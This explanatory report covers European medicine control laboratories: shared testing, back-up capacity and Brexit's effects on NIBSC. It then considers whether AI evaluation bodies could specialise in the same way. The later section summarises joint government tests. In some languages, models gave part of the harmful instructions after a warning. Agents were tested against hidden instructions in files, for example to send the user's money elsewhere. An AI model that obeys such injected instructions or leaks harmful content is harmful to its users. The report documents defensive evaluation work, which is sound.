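In this invented example, a company sells a generic amlodipine tablet for high blood pressure in Denmark and nine other countries. The steps in this example are based on the practice of the network and the Danish laboratory.

Since March 2020, every new medicine on these two routes has had to undergo a risk assessment before it goes on sale. The assessors use a standard template to record the risks they see and recommend tests. According to the EDQM, the database held about 2,200 templates by the end of 2023, but a tablet authorised before March 2020 may not have one.

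The Danish Medicines Agency then scores the tablet with a computer model. The score depends on how many people take the medicine, when the agency last checked it, what patients and doctors have complained about, and what earlier tests and inspections found. The scores produce a list of priorities for the next three years. A widely used tablet that nobody has checked for a long time would rank high. The agency revises the model regularly, partly to keep it from becoming predictable.

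Next, an analyst searches the database for earlier or planned tests. Generics often have different names in different countries, so it is safer to search by the procedure number the ten authorisations share. If nobody has tested the tablet recently, the laboratory registers its plan.

Danish staff call in packs from the Danish market. Another agency can send packs from its own market, which lets the Danish laboratory test more batches without setting up the method again. Sending packs in this way seems uncommon. According to the EDQM's *MRP/DCP Post-Marketing Surveillance Scheme*, only a small number of the samples tested in 2023 came from states or laboratories that did none of the testing themselves. If the Danish laboratory has no time, it can ask another laboratory to do the analysis, as it did for 11 medicines in 2024.

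The laboratory measures how much amlodipine the tablets contain, looks for impurities and checks how quickly the tablets dissolve. If one batch dissolves too slowly, the analysts rule out a mistake of their own, ask the company for an explanation and enter the result in the database.

All ten agencies can now read the report, but each has to find out whether the batch reached its own market. If it went to four countries, those four decide whether to recall it. The other six should still ask whether their tablets come from the same factory. The agency that led the original assessment handles any change to the production method or specification, because this would affect all ten authorisations.

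### Where duplication and gaps remain

Laboratories can still duplicate work if they register a test only after starting it, or if one of them searches for the wrong name. They may also repeat a test on purpose, which makes sense if the company has changed factories, several years have passed or the first result was close to the limit. The number of tests on a product therefore does not show how much work was wasted.

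A satisfactory result can also leave a gap in testing if other states rely on it too much. Suppose 2% of a tablet's batches are faulty. A laboratory that tests one random batch has a 2% chance of finding a fault, and one that tests three has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³). If nine other countries then don't test the tablet for years because the database lists it as satisfactory, sharing results has made them less careful than they should be.

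Another gap arises because laboratories tend to favour the same substances. The eight active ingredients they tested most often in 2023 included five for high cholesterol or heart and blood pressure problems: rosuvastatin, amlodipine, ramipril, atorvastatin and bisoprolol. This is partly sensible because millions of people take these medicines. But a laboratory that has already set up a method for one company's rosuvastatin can also test another company's cheaply. A medicine with few patients and a difficult method could stay near the bottom of every laboratory's list. The EMA can put such a medicine on the central list if it is centrally authorised, but no office can do the same for medicines authorised by other routes.

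Medicines authorised in only one state fall outside both programmes. The network covers some of them through joint studies, in which laboratories take samples in their own countries and test them using a common protocol. The EDQM's *Market Surveillance Studies* reports more than 60 of these studies since 1999. A study of rosuvastatin began in 2023 and may partly explain why that substance is among the most tested.

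The two programmes can also overlap, because some companies choose the central route for a generic and others choose the decentralised one. Since 2019, the EDQM has planned the central campaigns on generics around substances that the network's laboratories have already tested, which should save the laboratories from developing new methods.

### What the figures show

In 2023, laboratories completed roughly 1,300 projects on mutual recognition and decentralised products, about 15% of them on veterinary medicines. Results fell outside the specification in 3.4% of the projects, and laboratories found a regulatory issue in 0.5%.

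The EDQM gives the number of laboratories that issued these reports as 28 in its annual report but 25 on its page on the scheme, so the average is 46 or 52 projects each. It does not publish the number for each laboratory, and very different distributions would give the same average. For example, if three of 28 laboratories completed 250 projects each, the other 25 would average 22. The central programme's figures suggest that the real distribution is also uneven, but a laboratory that does little central testing may do a lot for its own country.

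At the end of 2023 the database held more than 17,800 records from 37 laboratories, so between nine and 12 of these laboratories issued no report that year. At the end of 2015 it held some 7,300 records from 34 laboratories, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *OMCL Network meets higher demand for independent experimental testing*. The database therefore grew by an average of about 1,300 records a year, the same as the number of projects in 2023. Laboratories entered 996 reports in 2015, after growth of about 10% a year since 2011. Testing seems to have grown briefly after 2015 and then levelled off.

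In the central programmes, only one product had a result outside its specification by 31 December 2023. That count was provisional because some tests continued into 2024, when the Danish laboratory finished three of its studies from the 2023 programme. One case is also too few to compare usefully with the 3.4% in the other scheme.

Authorities learn of most defects from sources other than the testing programme, mainly because manufacturers have to report them. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* records 553 reports of suspected defects in centrally authorised products that year. EMA confirmed 167 of them, and companies recalled batches of 11 products. Each of the previous four years had between nine and 11 recalls, whereas the testing programme led to only four in its first 20 years. These figures do not show how many companies take more care because they know a laboratory may test their medicine.

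### Are small states free-riding?

The EDQM estimates that for each product a state in the voluntary scheme tests, it receives results for an average of nine tested by others. If 28 laboratories did equal amounts of work and every result counted, the ratio would be 27 to one, so the estimate may include only products on the state's market. Manufacturing Chemist reported the same ratio for 2002 to 2015, so either it has barely changed or the EDQM has not recalculated it.

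A state that tests very little receives far more results from others for each test it runs, and larger states could reasonably complain that they are paying for its surveillance. But a laboratory loses nothing when another agency reads its report. States do harm if they cut their own testing because they expect others to continue, since everyone would then have fewer results.

The complaint is weak for the central programme, because the EMA funds the testing from companies' annual fees. Some small states also do more of this work per person than large ones. In 2017 Latvia, with about two million people, carried out two operations in the regular programme, while Italy, with about 60 million, carried out one. Small states have also joined the campaigns on generics. In 2011 Luxembourg tested four versions of clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, alongside Germany and France. Estonia carried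 out three operations in each of two later campaigns.

Italy is not necessarily free-riding either, since its control laboratory also does specialised vaccine testing for the network. A state's contribution to one programme is a poor measure of its total contribution.

Free-riding is more likely in the voluntary scheme, where states mostly pay for their own tests. A state without a laboratory can still contribute by sending samples, checking labels or, like Malta, assessing new medicines. Such assessments do not replace testing, but they provide risk information that laboratories need when choosing which of thousands of medicines to test. Estonia's medicines agency helped to organise a training session on risk assessment in October 2023, with participants from 24 countries.

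Judging whether a state does its share requires knowing how many projects its laboratory completed, how many samples and assessments it supplied, and what resources it had. The EDQM does not publish these figures by country for the voluntary scheme. The member that contributes least relative to its resources might well be a large state whose well-equipped laboratory completes few projects, rather than a small state with no laboratory.

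## Keeping every test covered when a laboratory is overloaded, closes or leaves

A network saves money by giving a scarce test to one specialist laboratory, but only while that laboratory keeps working. If a fire, a budget cut or a surge in samples stops it, no other member can run the test, and a new laboratory normally needs a year or more to set the test up. The network faced this risk when Denmark closed its radiopharmaceutical testing.

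For batch release, the network tries to have at least two laboratories for each product, which is recommended but not legally required. Milne gives the reason as "business continuity".

Two laboratories released batches of the COVID-19 vaccine Comirnaty. In its answers to a press enquiry, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2023) said that it had tested and released most batches, and that the Belgian laboratory Sciensano had released the other batches in the enquiry. Both laboratories therefore had the tests running and analysts practised in them, so either could take over the other's batches without a new method transfer.

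### How much a back-up laboratory adds

The figures in this part are invented. Suppose a laboratory cannot run a particular test 5% of the time, because an instrument has broken, an analyst is ill or a reagent is late. If no other laboratory can run it, the test is unavailable for about 18 days a year (0.05 × 365). Now suppose a back-up laboratory also cannot run the test 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Neither can run it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or about one day a year. A third laboratory would cut this to about an hour a year, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first back-up.

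A laboratory that loses an average of 18 days a year might lose one day every three weeks, or it might close for six months once every ten years. A manufacturer with two months' stock of released vaccine would hardly notice the single days, but in a six-month closure it would run out after two months and have none to sell for the next four. A back-up is therefore most useful in a long closure.

The back-up laboratory also has to be ready. If its reagents have expired or its only trained analyst has left, it may be unable to start when the main laboratory stops. A back-up that is ready only half the time leaves the test unavailable for about nine days a year (0.05 × 0.5 × 365) instead of one. The surest way to keep it ready is to send it real batches regularly.

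### Failures that stop both laboratories

The calculation for two laboratories assumes that they fail independently, but laboratories often depend on the same supplies, such as the manufacturer's own reagents. The next table, also with invented figures, shows the effect of a shared cause that stops every laboratory 1% of the time, while each laboratory's total time out of action stays at 5%.

| Laboratories able to run the test | Days missing a year, all failures independent | Days missing a year, with a shared cause |
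|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.7 |

If the same reagent shortage can stop testing at every laboratory, adding a third laboratory keeps the test covered for only about an extra half a day a year. The network would do better to spend the money on a larger stock of the reagent or another supplier.

Biological standards, which are preparations of agreed strength against which laboratories measure their samples, are an example of a shared supply. According to MHRA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21* (2021), the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) develops and produces over 90% of the standards used worldwide to assure the quality of biological medicines and diagnostics. NIBSC is also the UK's control laboratory for biological medicines. If one of its standards ran out, every laboratory and manufacturer that used it could be in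 difficulty at once.

NIBSC protects against this with a large stock. *NIBSC Highlights from 2018/19* (Donatantonio, 2019) reports that the institute held about 921,000 units and had shipped 175,000 that year. That is about five years' supply on average, but demand for a particular standard can jump, as it did that year for influenza reagents.

Some tests also depend on special animals. Laboratories check oral polio vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus, by injecting it into genetically modified mice to see whether it damages their nerves. If two laboratories buy their mice from the same breeder, an infection in the breeder's colony can leave both unable to run the test.

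A pandemic is harder to prepare for because, as with COVID-19, it reduces capacity and increases demand everywhere at the same time. Having two laboratories in different countries protects well against a fire but much less against a pandemic.

Using different techniques can make two laboratories less likely to fail together. If only one of them uses nuclear magnetic resonance, a worldwide shortage of parts for the instrument does not stop the other. However, using different techniques may lead them to disagree about a borderline batch.

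### How much room each laboratory needs

A back-up laboratory also needs enough spare capacity to do the other laboratory's work. If two equal laboratories share the testing of a product, each can fully replace the other only if it normally uses no more than half its capacity. With three, the limit is two-thirds, because the remaining two must each take on half of the missing laboratory's work. In general, *n* equal laboratories can cover the loss of one if each normally uses no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity.

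Suppose two hypothetical laboratories can each test 100 batches a month and normally test 80. If one closes for two months, the other receives 160 batches a month but can test only 100, so 120 batches are waiting when the closed laboratory reopens. Together they can then test 40 extra batches a month and need another three months to catch up, so the two-month closure disrupts supply for five months.

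A laboratory can keep half its capacity in reserve without leaving analysts idle. They can do research, develop methods or carry out routine surveillance, and postpone this work in an emergency. The laboratory's emergency capacity is therefore the amount of testing it could do if it put off everything that can wait.

NIBSC began preparing to test the AstraZeneca vaccine in July 2020 and reprioritised other work to free more staff for the testing. The MHRA credits NIBSC's preparations with making the first COVID-19 vaccine batch available on the day the agency approved the vaccine. More than a hundred of the institute's laboratory and support staff worked on the pandemic, according to the MHRA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2019/20* (2020).

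Weekend work is another reserve. Going from five days a week to seven adds up to 40% to a laboratory's capacity, so two equal laboratories could each normally run at 70% of their five-day capacity and still cover for each other. Staff can probably keep this up for a few weeks but not for six months. In a pandemic, each laboratory may also need its weekends for its own extra batches.

Many pairs of laboratories divide a product's batches unequally, so only one of the two may have a good back-up. If one tests 80 of 100 batches and the other tests 20, the smaller partner would have to do five times as much work to replace the larger one, while the larger would need to do only a quarter more to replace the smaller. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut gave no numbers for its division of Comirnaty with Belgium's Sciensano, so it is unclear how long Sciensano could have managed alone.

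### The United Kingdom leaves the EU system

When the UK left the EU, NIBSC, a major laboratory, left the system of mutual recognition but stayed open. It had tested vaccines, blood products and other biological medicines for the UK and the rest of Europe. Donatantonio reports that it issued 4,466 batch release certificates in 2018/19, almost all within its target times. It also taught the mouse test for polio vaccine at an annual workshop attended by European control laboratories, manufacturers and the World Health Organization.

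NIBSC's share of European batches does not appear to be public. Dividing its 4,466 certificates by a European total would be misleading, because NIBSC also certified batches for countries outside Europe and that figure may include certificates for plasma pools.

Manufacturers began moving to other laboratories before they had to. By 2018/19, NIBSC's batch releases of vaccines and blood products had fallen by 46% compared with 2017, although its certificates were still valid throughout the EU. Plasma pool testing was 40% higher in March 2019 than a year earlier, then dropped considerably. The UK was due to leave the EU at the end of March, so companies may have wanted their plasma certified before then. Donatantonio attributes the swings to manufacturers' uncertainty.

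Official statements did little to settle that uncertainty because the outcome kept changing. In February 2019, the UK published guidance for leaving without a deal, under which most batches would need a NIBSC certificate (Brennan, 2019, *UK Offers No-Deal Brexit Guidance for Biologics Manufacturers*). In its later *Update on Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR) testing*, NIBSC promised "business as usual" during the transition period. Manufacturers could not safely wait to see which applied because transferring a method takes so long.

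Companies also had to move their own quality control tests, which are separate from the official ones. According to *Brexit*, a notice for the pharmaceutical industry, a company could keep using a British testing site for a limited time under an exemption if it named a batch release site in the EU, supervised by a qualified person there, and took all the steps needed to move the testing. The head of the British industry association, ABPI, said that setting up new testing operations in two years would be challenging for many companies "at the best of times", and that COVID-19 had made it impossible.

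NIBSC had to prepare for either losing its European work or testing many more batches for the UK. It listed its staff's skills in a matrix covering all the divisions that release batches, so that managers could move people to where they were needed. It also ran a business continuity exercise and prepared prices for Brexit with and without a deal.

NIBSC's income was falling at the same time. About half of it came from fees, sales of standards and research funding, and the health department paid the rest. Income from batch release fell with the number of batches, and research grant income fell from £4.2 million to £2.7 million in a year. The MHRA's centres did not subsidise one another, so NIBSC could not count on medicines licensing fees to fill the gap. A specialist laboratory that loses its foreign customers still has to pay for instruments and trained staff, which its own country may then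 need more.

On the EU side, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut reports that Brexit led it to expand its capacity to take over official batch testing. Its published figures for 2019 and 2020 show no increase in this testing.

| Paul-Ehrlich-Institut | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches released on the basis of its own tests | 4,314 | 4,217 |
| Batches released on other states' tests or a document review | 8,775 | 9,437 |
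| Plasma pool certificates | 2,826 | 2,207 |

These Paul-Ehrlich-Institut figures do not disprove the institute's claim. NIBSC had lost much of its batch work by early 2019, so the German total for that year may already include some of that work. Other work may have moved after 2020 or gone to laboratories in other countries. No public source seems to show where NIBSC's European batches went.

Mutual recognition ended with the transition period on 31 December 2020. The EDQM explained that the EU-UK trade deal did not include recognition of official batch release for human vaccines, blood products or veterinary vaccines. From 1 January 2021, EU states no longer had to accept NIBSC certificates, although the institute's analysts and instruments had not changed.

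On 21 January 2021 a memorandum of understanding restored part of the relationship for human medicines. According to the EDQM, it made NIBSC an observer in the batch release network and allowed the two sides to share batch release information again. Laboratories on each side can therefore learn of vaccine faults found by the other. The memorandum did not restore recognition of certificates, which would need a formal agreement between the EU and the UK.

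A product that only NIBSC and one EU laboratory could test still had an approved test in the EU but lost its back-up laboratory. To follow the network's advice, the manufacturer had to find another laboratory and transfer the method again. However, NIBSC offered to test batches for Europe as a subcontractor to a European control laboratory. Such a contract could help during a long closure if the two laboratories had agreed on the terms and methods beforehand.

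The UK lost more back-up laboratories than the EU did. Before 2021 it could rely on certificates from laboratories across the EU. Afterwards, most batches for Great Britain needed a certificate from NIBSC, even if an EU laboratory had already tested them. The UK eased this requirement by recognising certificates for batches made and released in Switzerland and, for vaccines, Israel. For a fixed period, NIBSC also took EU certificates into account when deciding whether to test a batch in the laboratory or only review its documents. Northern Ireland continued to accept most EU certificates, so a batch sold throughout the UK could need two certificates.

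NIBSC may still take account of tests by other recognised laboratories, according to its *Control Testing of Biological Medicines*. That gives the UK some cover if one of NIBSC's own tests stops working, but the UK authorities have to decide whose results to use.

There seems to be no public record of a vaccine going untested in the EU because NIBSC left, but laboratories' batch release reports are confidential, so outsiders might never hear of a near miss. The network also had unusually long notice, which it would not have if a fire closed a laboratory. Four and a half years passed between the referendum in June 2016 and the end of recognition, enough time for several method transfers in a row.

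### A merger that kept the tests

NIBSC had already been through a merger on 1 April 2013, when it left the Health Protection Agency, a public health body, and became a centre of the MHRA (NIBSC, 2013). The MHRA confirms that NIBSC kept its specialist role as the official laboratory for batch release within the agency, and that it tested all the licensed COVID-19 vaccines certified for use in the UK.

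This merger posed little risk to test coverage. NIBSC joined a regulator, the MHRA, whose other control laboratory tests chemical medicines, so the two laboratories had little overlapping work to combine. A merger between two vaccine laboratories would be riskier because managers would want to save money by running each shared test at only one site, which would remove the back-up.

Rebuilding a closed group is slow. The NZ Herald reported on the closure of a Norwegian vaccine research group, which was not a control laboratory. A Norwegian official said that in another crisis the country could buy into a pharmaceutical company or "build up our own system again". A control laboratory has fewer choices, because it can't buy into the company whose vaccine it tests.

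### Signs that cover is failing

An agency that relies on a specialist laboratory can check for warning signs before a test becomes unavailable. The limits in the table are rules of thumb, not standards set by the network.

| What to check | When to worry | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that only one laboratory can run | The number is rising, or a product with no substitute depends on one | A back-up may exist only on a contact list |
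| Number and age of trained analysts | Fewer than three, or most are near retirement | Some may not have run the test recently |
| Turnaround times | They lengthen for several months in a row | A laboratory losing customers may become faster |
| Refused or postponed requests | The laboratory refuses work for lack of staff or reagents | Agencies may have stopped asking |
| Last time the back-up ran the test | More than a year ago | A practice sample may be easier than a real batch |

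A laboratory can quickly lose the ability to run a test when staff leave. If two analysts can run it and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 19% chance that at least one will leave (1 − 0.9²). If one does, the other has to run the test alone while training a replacement. This calculation assumes that the departures are independent, but two analysts of similar age may retire at about the same time.

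A published turnaround time may not show that a laboratory's testing has slowed. NIBSC's *Guidance for manufacturers of biological medicines* gives the institute's average as 3.9 days in 2019 and 2020. NIBSC starts counting when the last item for the batch arrives from the manufacturer, which is often the production protocol. If the samples arrive three weeks before the protocol, the tests could take two weeks longer than usual without changing the published figure.

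Quick results can also hide a loss of work. In 2018/19 only two batches exceeded NIBSC's 15-day limit, but the number of vaccine and blood product batches had fallen by almost half. An agency that looked only at speed would have thought the laboratory was in excellent shape, so it should also check the number of batches, income and the age of the instruments. That year NIBSC was preparing a case for replacing an ageing mass spectrometer, which had to compete with its other priorities for money.

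The best guide to whether a back-up laboratory is ready is when it last ran the test, because a recent result shows that its instrument and reagents work and its analysts can do the test. If the back-up receives no batches in normal times, the main laboratory can send it a few each year. Both should test the same samples and compare results, so that they find out before an emergency whether their results have begun to differ.

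### What spare capacity is worth

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fully staffed back-up costs €150,000 a year, and that without it a laboratory closure would stop testing for six months once every ten years. Over ten years, the back-up costs €1.5 million. Two months of stock would limit the shortage to four months, so the back-up is worth its cost if avoiding each month of shortage is worth more than €375,000. That seems easy to justify for the only vaccine against a dangerous disease. It is much harder to justify for one of several similar blood products, as long as the makers of the others can increase production.

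A cheaper arrangement may protect patients almost as well. Suppose the back-up keeps the reagents, trains two analysts and tests a few batches a year, but needs six weeks to reach full volume. This might cost €30,000 a year. Since the manufacturer has two months of stock, the back-up would reach full volume before the vaccine ran out. The agency should compare the restart time with how long the stock will last before it pays for a laboratory that can take over at once.

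Products with few batches are the hardest to cover. A €150,000 back-up adds €1,500 to the cost of each batch if it is spread over 100 batches a year, but €30,000 if it is spread over five. Charging a fee for each batch tested is also a poor way to fund a back-up, because it earns almost nothing in years when the main laboratory works well. An annual payment from the manufacturer, or from the states that depend on the test, would fund the back-up whether or not it is used.

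A medicine can sometimes be supplied without the official test. EU law makes official testing of vaccines optional for each state, so in an emergency an authority could release batches based on the manufacturer's own results and a review of the documents. Patients would then get the vaccine without the independent laboratory check, which does find faults. According to MHRA's *FOI 22/554* (2022), two batches of a COVID-19 vaccine gave results outside the specification at NIBSC. The manufacturer withdrew both, so they would not appear in a count of rejected batches.

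Suppose the official test stops one in every 1,000 batches that would otherwise reach patients, and an authority releases 40 batches without it. The chance that at least one is faulty is about 4% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). During a measles outbreak, most authorities would probably accept that risk, because leaving children unvaccinated is more dangerous. For a travel vaccine with three months of stock in the warehouse, the authority can wait for the back-up laboratory to start testing.

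## Whether AI evaluation bodies could specialise in the same way

AI evaluation bodies are public institutes or offices that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or for failures, such as giving harmful advice in one language after refusing it in another. Like control laboratories, they have far more to test than their staff can cover. Nine countries and the EU have joined an international network of these bodies. Its members have run tests together and divided some of the work, but they don't have to use each other's results.

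### The bodies and their resources

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, compares the bodies' resources shortly before they first met, so its figures are two years old. The more established institutes then had 20 to 30 staff each, about as many as the Danish medicines laboratory, and most annual budgets were around $10 million. The UK's institute had a much larger budget of about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, expected to have about 50 people in its safety unit.

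Other figures are amounts that governments promised or requested, which may differ from what the bodies have spent. Canada announced C$50 million without saying over how many years. The US administration asked for an extra $47.7 million for 2025 to cover its institute and related work on standards and testing. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists $37 million in set-up funding for Singapore in 2022. The UK's institute probably still has the most funding, since Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* described it as the world's best-funded in September 2026.

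| Body | Where it sits | Examples of its testing work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | Led the cybersecurity part of a 2025 joint exercise; publishes Inspect, software for running tests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National standards institute (NIST) | Adapted a set of hacking tasks that other members used |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Ran cybersecurity tests in the 2025 exercise |
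| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Led tests on languages, fraud and data leaks; used Moonshot, Singapore's testing software |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Public IT promotion agency | Repeated the Japanese part of the language tests |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Public electronics research institute (ETRI) | Varied the settings in the fraud and data leak tests |
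| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal government | Translated tasks and analysed agents' behaviour |
| French institute (INESIA) | Several public bodies | Contributed tasks in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent |

Some of these bodies do much more than test. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes a description of the Japanese institute's role as conducting surveys, examining evaluation methods and creating standards. A list of members is therefore as poor a guide to testing capacity as membership of the medicines network is.

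Only the EU can compel a company to give access to a model, while the other bodies mostly depend on agreements with companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate a serious risk at EU level, or to judge whether the company complies when its documents are not enough. The Commission may request access to the model and its source code, appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and fine a company that refuses access.

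### The network and its joint exercises

The bodies work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI network). It was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are the eight in the table plus Australia and Kenya. The UK became coordinator of the newly renamed network after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The UK is also the best-funded tester, whereas the medicines network is coordinated by the EDQM, which belongs to no single state.

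The AI network held its first joint exercise in November 2024 and has published long reports on two later ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which members tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in every language. Another AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades in the languages they knew.

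The models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues name Singapore as the leader of the exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders.

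The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can plan and use software tools to complete a task. The work was already divided by subject, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading on cybersecurity.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks, which members translated from English into eight other languages. Some requests were openly harmful. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. The tools only simulated these actions. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better of the two models behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its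 best language, and the other in about 35%.

For cybersecurity, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two openly available models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier tasks. They began with the same settings, then each varied different ones, such as how long the agent could work. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate far more than any setting. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

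This division lasted for one exercise, and several members worked on both subjects. Singapore and the UK organised the work, but no member gave up its own testing of either subject as a result. The exercise was therefore more like the medicines network's joint market studies than Denmark's radiopharmaceutical testing, on which other states relied. Members also studied testing methods more than the models themselves, and the reports do not show which model got which result. A government could not have used the reports to decide whether a particular model was safe.

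Members have also divided other work by subject. Australia and Canada jointly led a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### Which tests would suit a specialist

The AI network has not published a lasting division of testing. The division in the table below is inferred from what each kind of test requires. The first four rows are risks, and the last is a technique that could be used to test for several of them.

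| Kind of test | Main cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack, in simulated computer networks | Building realistic networks and keeping them working | One or two specialists |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Security-cleared experts and secure premises | One or two specialists, if governments agree to share results |
| Persuasion, in trials with human participants | Recruiting participants again for each model | One specialist to design the trial, several countries to run it |
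| Failures in particular languages | Native speakers who read the answers | A body in a country where people speak the language |
| Analysis of model internals | Rare researchers and access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | One or two specialists that companies trust |

Simulated networks are the closest match to an expensive laboratory instrument, but they can become useless much faster. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a network costs €3 million to build and €100,000 to use for each model. If the specialist tests 20 models on it, each test costs €250,000. If new models all start getting through the network easily, the specialist has to build a harder one. If that happens after five models, each test will have cost €700,000. Sharing still saves money, because ten bodies that each built a network would spend €30 million. But the specialist needs steady funding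 for new networks, and a body that stopped building them several years ago would have trouble starting again.

Specialising in trials with human participants would save money in a different way. Researchers might give one group an AI model and another only an internet search, then compare how well each group does a task. They have to recruit new people for every model, so a specialist that tests many models saves only a little on each trial. The larger saving comes if other countries accept the result. If a trial costs €200,000 (also an invented figure), ten countries that each run it on the same model spend €2 million in total. Results on persuasion may not apply in other countries, because an argument that works on people in London may not work on people in Nairobi.

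Language tests need little equipment, so there is less reason to concentrate them in one place. A body in Kenya can find Kiswahili speakers more easily than one in Canada, even if the Canadian body has more engineers. The joint exercises also showed a need for such speakers, because AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models avoided blunt refusals because they would be impolite, and a judge looking for a plain "no" could misread such answers. Language testing is the easiest specialism for a small body to offer in exchange for help with other tests.

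Analysing a model's internals, which means looking for signs of what it is computing as it produces an answer, may depend more on trust than on money. A company's weights are its most valuable secret, so it would probably prefer to show them to one institute than to ten. A small body with the right researchers could specialise in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### What the published proposals recommend

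In 2024, CSIS judged it too early to assign specialised responsibilities to members, since most of the bodies were only months old. It still recommended using each member's advantages in expertise, capacity and funding. More mature institutes, such as those of the US, the UK and Singapore, would do more of the work, while Kenya and Australia would contribute in more specialised ways. These roles could change as the bodies developed.

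Under the CSIS proposal, rich members would stay general and poor ones would fill particular gaps. In medicines, by contrast, a large laboratory such as the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut can also specialise. A UK institute that tried to cover every risk would spread its experts thinly, even with £50 million a year.

Other proposals deal with organisation. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests core members with full decision-making powers, associates with access to some shared resources, and observers. *Safer together*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, argues for a central secretariat. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations* proposes nine criteria for deciding whether a government, a contractor, a grant-funded outsider or the AI company itself should develop a test. The criteria cover capability first, then suitability. A company might be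 the most capable developer of a test for its own model but unsuitable because of its financial interest.

The same two questions would help in choosing between countries. The US is home to many of the leading AI companies, so its centre, CAISI, may be the most capable tester of their models, but other states could doubt its neutrality. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium run by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, will also promote the use of US-developed AI. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the network. CAISI may still test fairly, but states that rely on a control laboratory's certificates would worry if that laboratory also had a duty to promote its own country's vaccines.

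The clearest objections to specialisation come from CSIS itself. If each member led a different project, the network could lose time and focus, and some members might have to lead before they were ready. Working together also takes staff time that small bodies lack. There is more general political resistance too. Business Standard reports that President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and a binding duty to accept foreign test results would probably meet the same response. CSIS received support for its paper from Microsoft, which could benefit if one set of tests replaced ten, but that does not make the paper's practical objections less convincing.

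### Access to the same model

A control laboratory can test a vaccine because the manufacturer sends it samples from the batch. An AI evaluation body can be just as sure of what it is testing if the model is open, since every tester can download identical weights. The language exercise and the cybersecurity tests used only open models, so they show little about the harder case, where a company keeps the model on its own computers.

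The UK institute's recent experience shows how fragile access to such models can be. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cited the Telegraph. Anthropic had also not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and gave no explanation. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Britain's AI minister said he was confident the institute could now test the latest models, but added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

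The UK had years of notice before it lost recognition of its medicine certificates, and it kept its vaccines and instruments. An AI institute, by contrast, can lose access to the models it tests in a day because of a decision in another country. If other states had given up their own cyber tests and relied on the UK, they would have lost testing of the newest American models at the same time as the UK did.

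The EU's powers are a more secure basis for access, but they serve to enforce EU law on models that companies put on the European market. They would probably help less with testing before release, and not at all with a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission could use a specialist inside the EU by appointing experts from a national body to evaluate a model. Those experts would be working for the Commission, though, and might be unable to share what they found with other members of the AI network.

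Companies can also adjust a model's safeguards or give it new tools after a test without changing its name, whereas a vaccine batch changes only as it ages. Suppose a company updates its model every eight weeks and a specialist needs six weeks for a full test. If the specialist starts on the day of release, the result describes the current version for only two weeks. If early access lets the specialist start six weeks before release, the result is ready on release day and stays current for all eight weeks.

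A useful test report would have to identify the exact version of the model, its active safeguards and the tools it could use. The company could also promise to keep an unchanged copy available so that others could check the result. After a small update, another body could repeat a few cheap automated tests and ask the specialist for a new full test only if the scores had changed, though the cheap tests could miss an important difference. These suggestions are inferences from how control laboratories handle batches.

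### An agreed method

Control laboratories already have validated tests and common guidelines, whereas the AI network has only begun to agree on methods. The network completed its first guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in summer 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

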